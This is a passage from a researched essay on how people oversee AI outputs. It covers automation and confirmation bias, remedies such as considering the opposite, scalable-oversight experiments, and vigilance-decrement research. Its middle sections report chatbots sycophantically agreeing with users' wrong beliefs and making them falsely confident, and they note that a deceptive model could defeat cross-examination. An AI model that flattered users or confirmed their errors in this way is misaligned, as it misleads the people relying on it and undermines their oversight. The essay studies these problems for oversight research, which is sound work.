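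In their 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues reported that participants who had to type the correct figure flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of participants without the extra step, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made participants less willing to flag figures, but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. That could still be dangerous where a missed error is much more harmful than a false alarm.

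Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones.

These results don't show that employers should choose sceptics to check an AI's work, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, and few employers would use an AI that was wrong that often. Suppose a sceptic and an enthusiast are equally good at spotting errors (d′ = 1), but the sceptic's criterion is −0.3 and the enthusiast's is 0.3. When four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic judges 70% of them correctly and the enthusiast 67%. When only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy falls to 59% and the enthusiast's rises to 78%. The sceptic still catches more of the errors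 (79% against 58%) but also raises many more false alarms.

Because attitudes weren't randomly assigned, the sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Participants also didn't record their own reading of a table before they saw the AI's figure, so the experiment measures overreliance, not confirmation bias about the emissions. Someone who believes AI is reliable may not look for errors because they are protecting that belief, or simply because they trust the AI.

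Error detection also depended on what participants knew. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. People will struggle to identify a mistake if they don't know the rule it breaks, however suspicious they are.

### How a chatbot closes the loop

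Unlike the AI's answers in these experiments, a chatbot's answers can depend on what the user believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?". The chatbot will probably agree, but it would probably also agree with someone who asked whether films are getting shorter. If users treat this agreement as a second opinion, they become more confident because of a belief they put into the question themselves.

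Search engines can have a similar effect. Someone who worries about coffee may search for "caffeine health risks" and find pages about risks. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Leung and Urminsky (2025) in which people didn't recognise that such searches were one-sided. But a chatbot can write a new answer to suit the question, whereas a search engine selects from existing pages.

One likely cause of sycophancy is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, and people tend to prefer agreement to correction. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, therefore compares chatbots to a flattering mirror. It uses "artificial confidence" to mean certainty that comes from the conversation rather than from the quality of the evidence.

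Comparing language models to a mirror is useful because they often agree with users' wrong beliefs, but it goes too far because they don't always do so. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Wang and colleagues (2025) on seven families of language models. When a user stated a wrong belief, the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average, with rates from 47% to 95%. Newer models may behave differently.

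Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which short conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In work by Cheng and colleagues (2025) on personal conflicts, sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In both cases, people preferred or trusted the sycophantic version more, so users may not avoid such systems on their own.

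### Wason's task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot can mislead even a user who has no confirmation bias, so the users' own bias may not explain these effects. The user in their model follows Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot chooses its examples without regard to what the user believes.

Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers" and 100 users have seen 2, 4, 6. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and a 20% chance that it is "three even numbers". Eighty users propose the narrow rule to the chatbot and 20 propose the broad one. The chatbot then gives each user an example that fits their guess. Suppose also that one in ten sets of three even numbers goes up by two.

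The 80 users who proposed the narrow rule all see a set such as 8, 10, 12. This is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so their odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1 and they become 98% sure. Of the other 20, two happen to see such a set and also become 98% sure of the narrow rule, while 18 see a set that rules it out. So 82 people are almost certain of a false rule. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the true rule, about 90 of the 100 would have seen the narrow rule fail.

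Yet average confidence in the narrow rule is still 80%, as it was at the start. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. If h is a hypothesis, d₀ the original evidence and d₁ the chatbot's example, then:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) over all users = p(h | d₀)

Because the examples depended only on the users' own guesses, the users as a group have learned nothing about the rule. But each user sees only their own examples, which keep fitting their guess, and most become more certain.

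To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's task with a chatbot, GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then gave them two more sets of numbers, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The true rule was "three even numbers". The chatbot chose all the sets, so participants, unlike Wason's students, couldn't search in a biased way.

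| How the chatbot chose new sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on which sets to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on which sets to choose, had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People given random sets found the rule about five times as often. More people dropped out of the random group, but this can't explain the gap. Even if a sixth of that group had left and all of them had failed, about 25% of the group would have found the rule.

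The ordinary chatbot raised participants' confidence by only about five points, so most of the harm came from its failure to lower their confidence. After two random sets, participants' confidence fell by more than half of the scale, and it needed to fall because most of them still had the wrong rule.

Sets that contradicted participants' guesses helped less than random sets, possibly because a set such as 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order", while a random set such as 10, 4, 16 refutes both. Discovery rates did not differ statistically significantly between contradicting and confirming sets. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was instructed to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. Since they did no worse than participants with the ordinary chatbot, the choice of examples may matter more than the flattery.

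The experiment isolates the chatbot's contribution, not confirmation bias in the user. People who also look for agreement would presumably do worse, but the experiment didn't test this. The task was a five-minute puzzle with little at stake. Batista and Griffiths don't know why the ordinary chatbot chose sets that confirmed a user's guess. It may have treated the guess as a request for an example.

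A chatbot may also be poor at testing its own ideas. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gives language models Wason's task and compares how often they try sets that contradict their current hypothesis and sets that fit it. It cites an earlier version of the task in which the models succeeded at most 26% of the time. If people and models both tend to look for confirmation, a model asked for a second opinion is less likely to catch a person's mistake.

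### Blaming the wrong adviser

Bad results should eventually correct a false belief about an AI, but only if people can tell what caused the results. This is difficult when results come late and several systems have given advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this problem with a naval strategy game. The analysis covered 26 participants, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Every minute, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players saw the final score only at the end.

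Parakh and Feigh varied the difficulty of the games, the quality of the advisers and whether players saw how confident the advisers were. For their main analysis, they combined these conditions and compared what players did after good and bad games.

Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from early to late attacks after a bad game, while after a good game they more often attacked early again. The difference was significant (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, because players changed when they attacked instead of how they defended, which mattered more. An operator who does this could keep trusting the adviser that caused the loss.

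However, Parakh and Feigh inferred from players' moves whom they blamed. They had asked players about each adviser's mistakes but did not analyse the answers. A player who delayed an attack to keep aircraft in reserve may have understood that the defence was failing and chosen a poor way to fix it. No group received immediate feedback or worked with a single adviser, so the experiment can't show that delayed feedback or the second adviser caused the mistake.

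## Tested remedies for confirmation bias

One remedy for confirmation bias is to ask what we would conclude if the opposite were true. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to see. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

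People who don't notice their own bias probably think they are already being fair, so they see nothing to change when told to be fair. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task. For example, someone reading a study that supports the death penalty can ask whether its method would seem as convincing if the result had been the opposite. Axt and To (2024) suggest in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* that considering the opposite makes people less certain and less reliant on whichever outcome is easiest to imagine.

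The effect of considering the opposite can be small. The paper *Considering the opposite* dealt with confirmation bias, but *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the technique against anchoring. Participants who started from a high anchor estimated a 74% chance, on average, of using the same supplier again, compared with 68% when they considered the opposite. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and would not be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test.

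When people work with an AI system, a remedy can act before they see its answer, while they weigh it, or after the decision.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt the AI's answer. She also sees where the two disagree, and so which cases to recheck. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this kind, which they called "cognitive forcing functions", design features that interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think. De Brito Duarte and Campos give checklists, delayed answers and answers shown only on request as other examples.

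According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But it also cites a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. This is a serious weakness, because such people are probably the most likely to accept an AI's answer without checking it.

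Deciding first is also a better remedy for automation bias than for confirmation bias. If a radiologist and the AI make the same mistake, recording her reading first won't help, because the AI's answer appears to confirm hers. If the AI disagrees with her and is right, she may stick to her recorded reading, as de Brito Duarte and Campos warn.

A fall in overreliance therefore doesn't show that a forcing function has reduced confirmation bias. To test this, researchers could record people's beliefs in an earlier session, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists, and then randomly assign some of them to commit to an answer again just before seeing the AI's. They could then compare the two groups on cases where the AI correctly contradicts a person's earlier belief.

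### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested a version of considering the opposite in *Confirmation bias*, their 2025 paper on overseeing AI systems. They wanted to know whether people can check the answers of a model that knows more than they do. Both experiments used models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current systems.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four difficult two-option questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer with a probability, chatted freely with GPT-3.5 and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. Half of them also read two AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right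 on three of each person's four.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues report that participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. These figures imply that participants failed to accept about 103 of the model's 576 right answers. This was more than the 72 errors they corrected, so they scored lower than the model.

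In 20 of those 72 successes, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning the chatbot in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions probably won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

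Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer. The average shift in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Someone who started 50% sure of the model's answer would end up 74% sure with the arguments and 83% sure without them.

By Bayes' rule, an answer from a model that is right three times in four should multiply the odds in favor of that answer by 3. People who read both arguments therefore changed their beliefs by about the right amount on average, while the others changed theirs too much. This benchmark is rough because participants knew only that the model was usually right, and because a chat can provide more information than the answer alone.

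The arguments also seemed to help when the model was wrong. People who had read them were more accurate in those cases (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. But this analysis was exploratory, not planned in advance, so it needs to be replicated. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned test found no significant benefit. The published conference version includes these two accuracy figures but not the exploratory result, which is in the longer paper.

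The arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 for people who read them and 0.329 for people who didn't. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. People who didn't read the arguments trusted the model more, and their confidence was usually justified because the model was usually right. The average shift can also be the right size even when many individuals moved too far or not far enough.

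Participants in this experiment read the arguments instead of writing their own. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* distinguishes reading from writing. In "counter-explanation", people write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, while in "counter-speech" they read three and try to think of others. Reading is less work, but it may be easier to do without thinking. It still takes effort, and de Brito Duarte and Campos argue that arguments for and against every option can increase automation bias by overloading people.

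### An AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against a view whether or not it is wrong. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model took this role, arguing against either an AI's recommendation or the majority opinion in a group. It also describes "Deliberative AI", in which the person and the AI each present their views before discussing them.

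A devil's advocate objects whether or not the operator is right, just as an adviser that always agrees would agree either way, so the fact that it objects should not change anyone's mind. Only the content of the objection can help, and only if the operator can judge it.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), groups made decisions with a language model as devil's advocate. One junior member said in an interview that the model made them feel less alone in disagreeing. This could matter for a junior doctor who has noticed an AI's mistake but hesitates to contradict a consultant. However, participants described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome would be the same. Interviews can show that people found the devil's advocate tiring or reassuring, but not that it improved their decisions.

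Persuasive objections can also change judgements that weren't wrong. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people were given trolley dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. These dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, yet counterarguments from a language model substantially influenced people's judgements and even reversed some. People who were less confident or found the dilemma harder changed their minds more often. In oversight, a devil's advocate may therefore have the most influence on the hardest cases, whether or not its objection is sound.

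In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose making AI systems deliberately harder to use. Under their "scaffolded cognitive friction", several AI agents present conflicting reasoning and the user has to decide between them. They argue that a single, fluent answer makes people stop thinking too soon, but they have not tested whether their approach improves decisions. They acknowledge that agents built on similar models may produce only the appearance of debate, and that a user whose eyes move back and forth between the arguments may be analysing them or may be confused.

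### Explanations, sources and questions

Explaining an AI's answer can help operators, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on when explanations help. The main condition is that checking the AI's answer must be easy compared with solving the task alone. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that a 60-page lease allows pets. The tenant can check the answer in a minute if the AI quotes the clause, but if it gives a plausible paragraph about how leases usually work, the tenant still has to read the lease to check the answer.

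*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions. But sources encouraged people to rely on right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

Asking a question may also work better than giving a verdict. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people who received the AI's assessment as a question became better at telling good claims from bad ones than people who received a causal explanation or no feedback. Withholding part of the AI's solution is less promising. In another study the paper cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the solution than when they saw no explanation, but they relied on them least when they saw the complete solution.

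Giving people more text to read does not by itself remedy confirmation bias. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants used an AI's recommendations to predict people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Some also received analyses written by a language model, either all at once or one after another. Neither format significantly changed participants' accuracy, how often they adopted the AI's wrong answers, or how often they rejected its right ones.

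Another option is to show the operator how confident the AI is. An operator who knows that the AI is 95% sure about one scan and 60% sure about another can spend more time on the second. But this works only if the percentages are accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence across the experiments they pooled.

### Research after seeing the answer

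In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes on online research, without using other AI systems, before giving a final probability. Participants knew GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

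GPT-4 also gave half of the participants six questions as research guidance to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word that distinguished the two options.

The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. In the second wave, after the researchers had changed the pay and instructions, they did no worse. One problem was the quality of the guidance. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

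Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants believed the answer once they had read it, then counted support for any part of it in its favour. The rise in confidence may be a sign of bias, because evidence should on average lower an unbiased person's confidence in a wrong answer. But it could also have happened because some of the websites were misleading or participants misunderstood them.

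In their written reasons, participants who found nothing that contradicted the AI often mistook this for support for its answer. That inference is reasonable only if the search would probably have found an error if there was one. Suppose someone is 75% sure that the AI is right. If a search would uncover 80% of its errors and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing should make them 94% sure. If it would uncover only 20%, they should be 79% sure. A non-expert who spends 20 minutes reading about surgery may uncover closer to 20% of the errors while feeling that they would uncover closer to 80%.

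Paying participants for correct answers didn't prevent the rise in confidence either. The 39 participants in the second wave earned an extra $15 for each of up to 45 correct answers, much more than the bonus Beck and colleagues offered, but they also became more confident in wrong answers.

A separate group of ten people answered the questions using only web searches and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group was small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show that people would do as well without the AI. But they suggest that people differ greatly in how well they do research, even when group averages are similar.

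### Why an earlier result looked better

These results seem to conflict with *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either did alone. They suggested participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found little sign of this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

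They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. By answering the 30 and accepting the model's answers to the others, the person gets 79 right (30 + 49), nine more than the model alone, but catches none of the model's errors on the other 70. If a better model also gets those 30 right, the person no longer adds to its score.

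This explanation is plausible but unproven. Difficult questions probably lead to both longer chats and more wrong answers, so the transcripts don't show that cross-examination is useless. The strategy also can't explain Bowman and colleagues' results on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. Recchia and colleagues found no link between chat length and accuracy in those results. Participants had five minutes and couldn't read the whole story, so they had little knowledge of their own to use.

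### Feedback and training

Feedback after a decision can show an operator where her belief misled her. Axt and To cite weather forecasters, who are very accurate at predicting rain, partly because they soon find out whether they were right. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether the AI missed a tumour, or may never find out. Feedback on old cases with known answers would be faster, though someone has to establish those answers first.

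Training can provide such feedback deliberately. Axt and To describe an interactive course that first led people into confirmation bias, then showed them how biased they had been and played videos of experts explaining the problem. The course reduced confirmation bias in a new situation. Business students who had taken it did better on a later case study that often triggers the bias. In separate work, a game with feedback on players' own confirmation bias had lasting effects on other biases, such as the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character rather than their circumstances.

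These studies weren't about AI, and it is unclear how far such training carries over to new tasks. Axt and To describe an experiment on logical reasoning in which training worked only when people both learned abstract principles and practised on specific examples. This suggests that a general lecture on confirmation bias won't be enough to prepare people to oversee AI. A radiologist would probably also need to practise on scans where the AI agrees with a common misreading, and on others where it correctly contradicts one.

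### Do the remedies only make people accept less?

Many of these remedies could work simply by making people suspicious of everything the AI produces, which would lower the criterion without raising sensitivity. This would still look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance.

In the chat experiment, participants' corrections and losses correspond to a d′ and a criterion of about 0.6 each. The table compares these participants with two hypothetical groups, one more suspicious and the other better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

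| 768 answers, 192 of them wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Participants in the chat experiment | 72 | 103 | 71% |
| More suspicious (criterion 0) | 119 | 220 | 62% |
| Better at telling them apart (d′ 1.2) | 94 | 64 | 79% |

The more suspicious group corrects 47 more errors than the real participants but loses 117 more right answers. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The group with the higher d′ corrects more errors and loses fewer right answers, and is the only group that beats the model.

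Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4's research guidance made people more sceptical only when the AI was right: they moved less far towards its right answers than people without the guidance, but just as far towards its wrong ones.

Showing arguments for both answers looks better on this test, because the exploratory analysis found higher accuracy when the model was wrong and no matching loss when it was right. If the whole difference between 69% and 73% came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions was about 16 points higher with the arguments. That would be a large benefit, but the overall difference may be due to chance, and the models were from 2023.

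There is also some evidence that sources and questions help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both direct people to something they can check, such as a passage in a document or a step in an argument. A delay gives them more time but no new evidence about whether the AI is right.

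## What the vigilance decrement is, and what it is confused with

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects errors the longer she checks for them. It can cause an operator to miss an AI's errors even when she has no opinion about its answers. If she misses 30% of errors in both her first ten minutes and her last ten, she has a different problem, because her detection rate hasn't fallen.

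### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could work before they started missing things. He built a simple substitute for the radar screen and published the results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes how participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, like the hand of a clock without numbers. The pointer moved one step every second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements.

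The task was easy, but participants missed many more skips after the first half hour and did not improve during the rest of the two-hour session. Those who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully. Noyes adds in a short history of the field that participants also became slower to report the skips they did notice.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three early laboratories, where signals appeared about 30 times an hour. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

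Mackworth also tried giving people a reason to concentrate. Some participants were waiting for a telephone call, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but they improved sharply once it came. Others had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and they knew to expect more signals then, but this had no effect. The call both encouraged and interrupted people, so we can't tell which helped, but the danger zone result suggests that knowing when to concentrate isn't enough.

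### Two operators who miss the same errors

Until the early 1960s, most researchers measured the decrement by counting missed signals, which shows that an operator has got worse but not how. Suppose two operators check AI outputs for errors, both starting with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. By the end of a long watch, one has become reluctant to flag anything, while the other has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The table shows how each would do on 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and adds a third operator who stops looking at some outputs.

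| 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of them at the start (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| Reluctant to flag (d′ = 2, c = 0.5) | 35 | 15 | 63 |
| Worse at telling them apart (d′ = 1, c = 0) | 35 | 15 | 293 |
| Ignores 18% of outputs (otherwise d′ = 2, c = 0) | 35 | 15 | 124 |

All three now catch 69% of the errors, so a manager who counts only misses would think they had the same problem. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the general case for looking at false alarms as well.

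The two operators need different remedies. If the reluctant operator lowers her threshold to where it was, she will again catch 42 errors and raise 151 false alarms. If the operator who has lost discrimination lowers hers until she catches 42, she will raise 475 false alarms, on half of all the correct outputs, so telling her to be more suspicious would be a poor remedy.

The operator who ignores some outputs is harder to diagnose. On the outputs she looks at, she is as able to spot errors and as willing to flag them as ever. But her hit rate of 69% and false-alarm rate of 13% give a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.3 under the usual formulas, so she appears to have become both less able to spot errors and more reluctant to flag them.

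### Rival explanations

According to resource depletion theory, watching for rare signals uses up a limited supply of mental energy. Grier and colleagues (2003) argued that such tasks take effort, contrary to researchers' traditional view that they are tedious but undemanding. If energy runs out, d′ should fall, and fall fastest when signals are hard to recognise and the operator has little time for each.

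Underload theories propose nearly the opposite, that too little happens in the task to hold the operator's attention, so she starts responding mindlessly or her mind wanders. These theories predict lapses of attention in which she misses obvious errors as well as subtle ones, and they predict that a more demanding task could help.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* describes a 1984 experiment in which Warm and colleagues varied how demanding a task was. Participants watched pairs of digits. When they had to report any pair that differed by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection rose over time. Later experiments failed to reproduce the rise, so it is not good evidence for underload.

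According to resource control theory (Thomson, Besner and Smilek, 2015), people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start, but they become worse at keeping it on the task, and more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. Both this theory and depletion predict a fall in d′, so finding one doesn't distinguish between them. Reports of mind-wandering should help more, because resource control predicts that they rise along with misses. The two do go together, as the title of *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) indicates, but fatigue may also make the mind wander.

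Another possibility is that the operator's effort falls because its opportunity cost rises. After an hour without an error, answering emails may start to seem more worthwhile than continuing to watch. If this is right, a good enough reason to concentrate should restore performance without rest. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment fits this prediction, but the danger zone doesn't. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) proposes a related model, in which effort over a watch depends on what the person infers about the situation.

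None of these theories directly explains why operators would become more reluctant to flag. Craig suggested in 1978 that they start out expecting too many signals and gradually adjust their reports to match the actual number. The operator in the first row of the table flags 193 outputs to catch 42 errors. To flag only about 50, as many as there are errors, she would have to raise her criterion to about 0.95, and would then catch just 26 errors even though her skill had not changed. Craig found support for this explanation in the results of 30 published studies. This adjustment could matter particularly after training, since courses often include many more errors than the job does.

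Jumping spiders also show the decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which the spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%. Spiders presumably don't mind-wander the way people do, so mind-wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that every theory contains some truth and that several causes often operate at once. This is plausible, but it makes the theories hard to refute. The depletion theory is particularly hard to test because it doesn't specify how much energy a given task should use. McCarley, in *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), calls it "at best a qualitative and vague model".

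### Does sensitivity really fall?

The depletion explanation is correct only if sensitivity (d′) falls, while Craig's explanation requires only that the criterion become stricter. The first studies to apply signal detection theory to the question, in 1963, produced contradictory results. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity fell.

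In 1979, Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. His participants heard sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Everyone reported fewer signals over time, but d′ fell only in the group that had to compare each sound with memory at the faster rate. By analogy, an operator who can see an AI's summary next to the original document may be safer than one who has to remember what the document said, especially if she has only two seconds to check each summary.

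See and colleagues argued for a more general loss in a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of these conditions. They calculated effect size as the fall from the first to the last period of the watch, divided by a measure of the random variation in people's scores. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55. The loss depended on how fast the events came and what people had to judge, but they concluded that it was much more common than researchers had believed.

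Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this kind of evidence in 2016. They argued that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people raise hardly any false alarms, which makes a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an operator catches 48 of 50 errors in her first hour and raises two false alarms. She then becomes more reluctant to flag and catches 40. Her false alarms should fall too, but they can fall by at most two. The data therefore show many fewer hits and almost the same number of false alarms, as they would if she had become worse at spotting errors.

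To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some of them named creatures without four legs, which are easier to confuse with the targets and so produce more false alarms. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity didn't fall.

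This shows that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but not that the losses in the 138 conditions were. Fraulini and colleagues published a critical reply in 2017, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research.

How researchers calculate sensitivity also matters. Some use a measure called A′ instead of d′. If h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

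A′ = ½ + (h − f)(1 + h − f) ÷ [4h(1 − f)]

In 2021, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles used simulations to show that A′ falls when the criterion moves away from zero, even if true sensitivity is constant. For the reluctant operator in the table, A′ falls from 0.906 to 0.893, although her d′ stays at 2. This fall is about two thirds as large as the one from 0.905 to 0.886 that Feltmate, Klein and a colleague found in a 2020 experiment.

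### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

The hit rate and false-alarm rate alone aren't enough to measure changes in sensitivity, criterion and lapses together. McCarley and Yamani therefore varied how obvious the signals were and plotted how often people reported a signal at each level.

We could do the same for an operator checking figures, using errors of 1%, 10% and 100%. If her criterion rises, she needs a larger error before she flags it, so the whole curve shifts towards larger errors. If her sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep because she distinguishes less sharply between small and large errors. If she has lapses, she sometimes misses even a figure that is twice what it should be.

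McCarley and Yamani's first study, published in 2021, found all three changes. Later work has mostly supported two of them. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people and found that lapses explained what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* reported decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence either way on sensitivity.

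*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports the clearest result against a loss of sensitivity. In its experiment, 356 people judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute, against a flickering background that the researchers had added to encourage such a loss. The criterion rose and lapses became more common, but the evidence was decisively against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had found a loss and concluded that its statistical model was wrong.

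Those tasks all involved looking at shapes and positions. Checking an AI's work usually means judging what words or numbers mean, and Gyles and colleagues tested a task closer to that. They asked people to imagine they were monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from normal activity, where the numbers averaged 490, or malicious activity, where they averaged 510. The numbers varied enough that nobody could be right every time. The researchers compared the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch for 180 people.

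Participants' hit and false-alarm rates each fell by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. But the model's estimates suggested that lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, that participants became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse, and that they became slightly better at averaging the numbers, possibly through practice. These changes were small and partly cancelled each other out.

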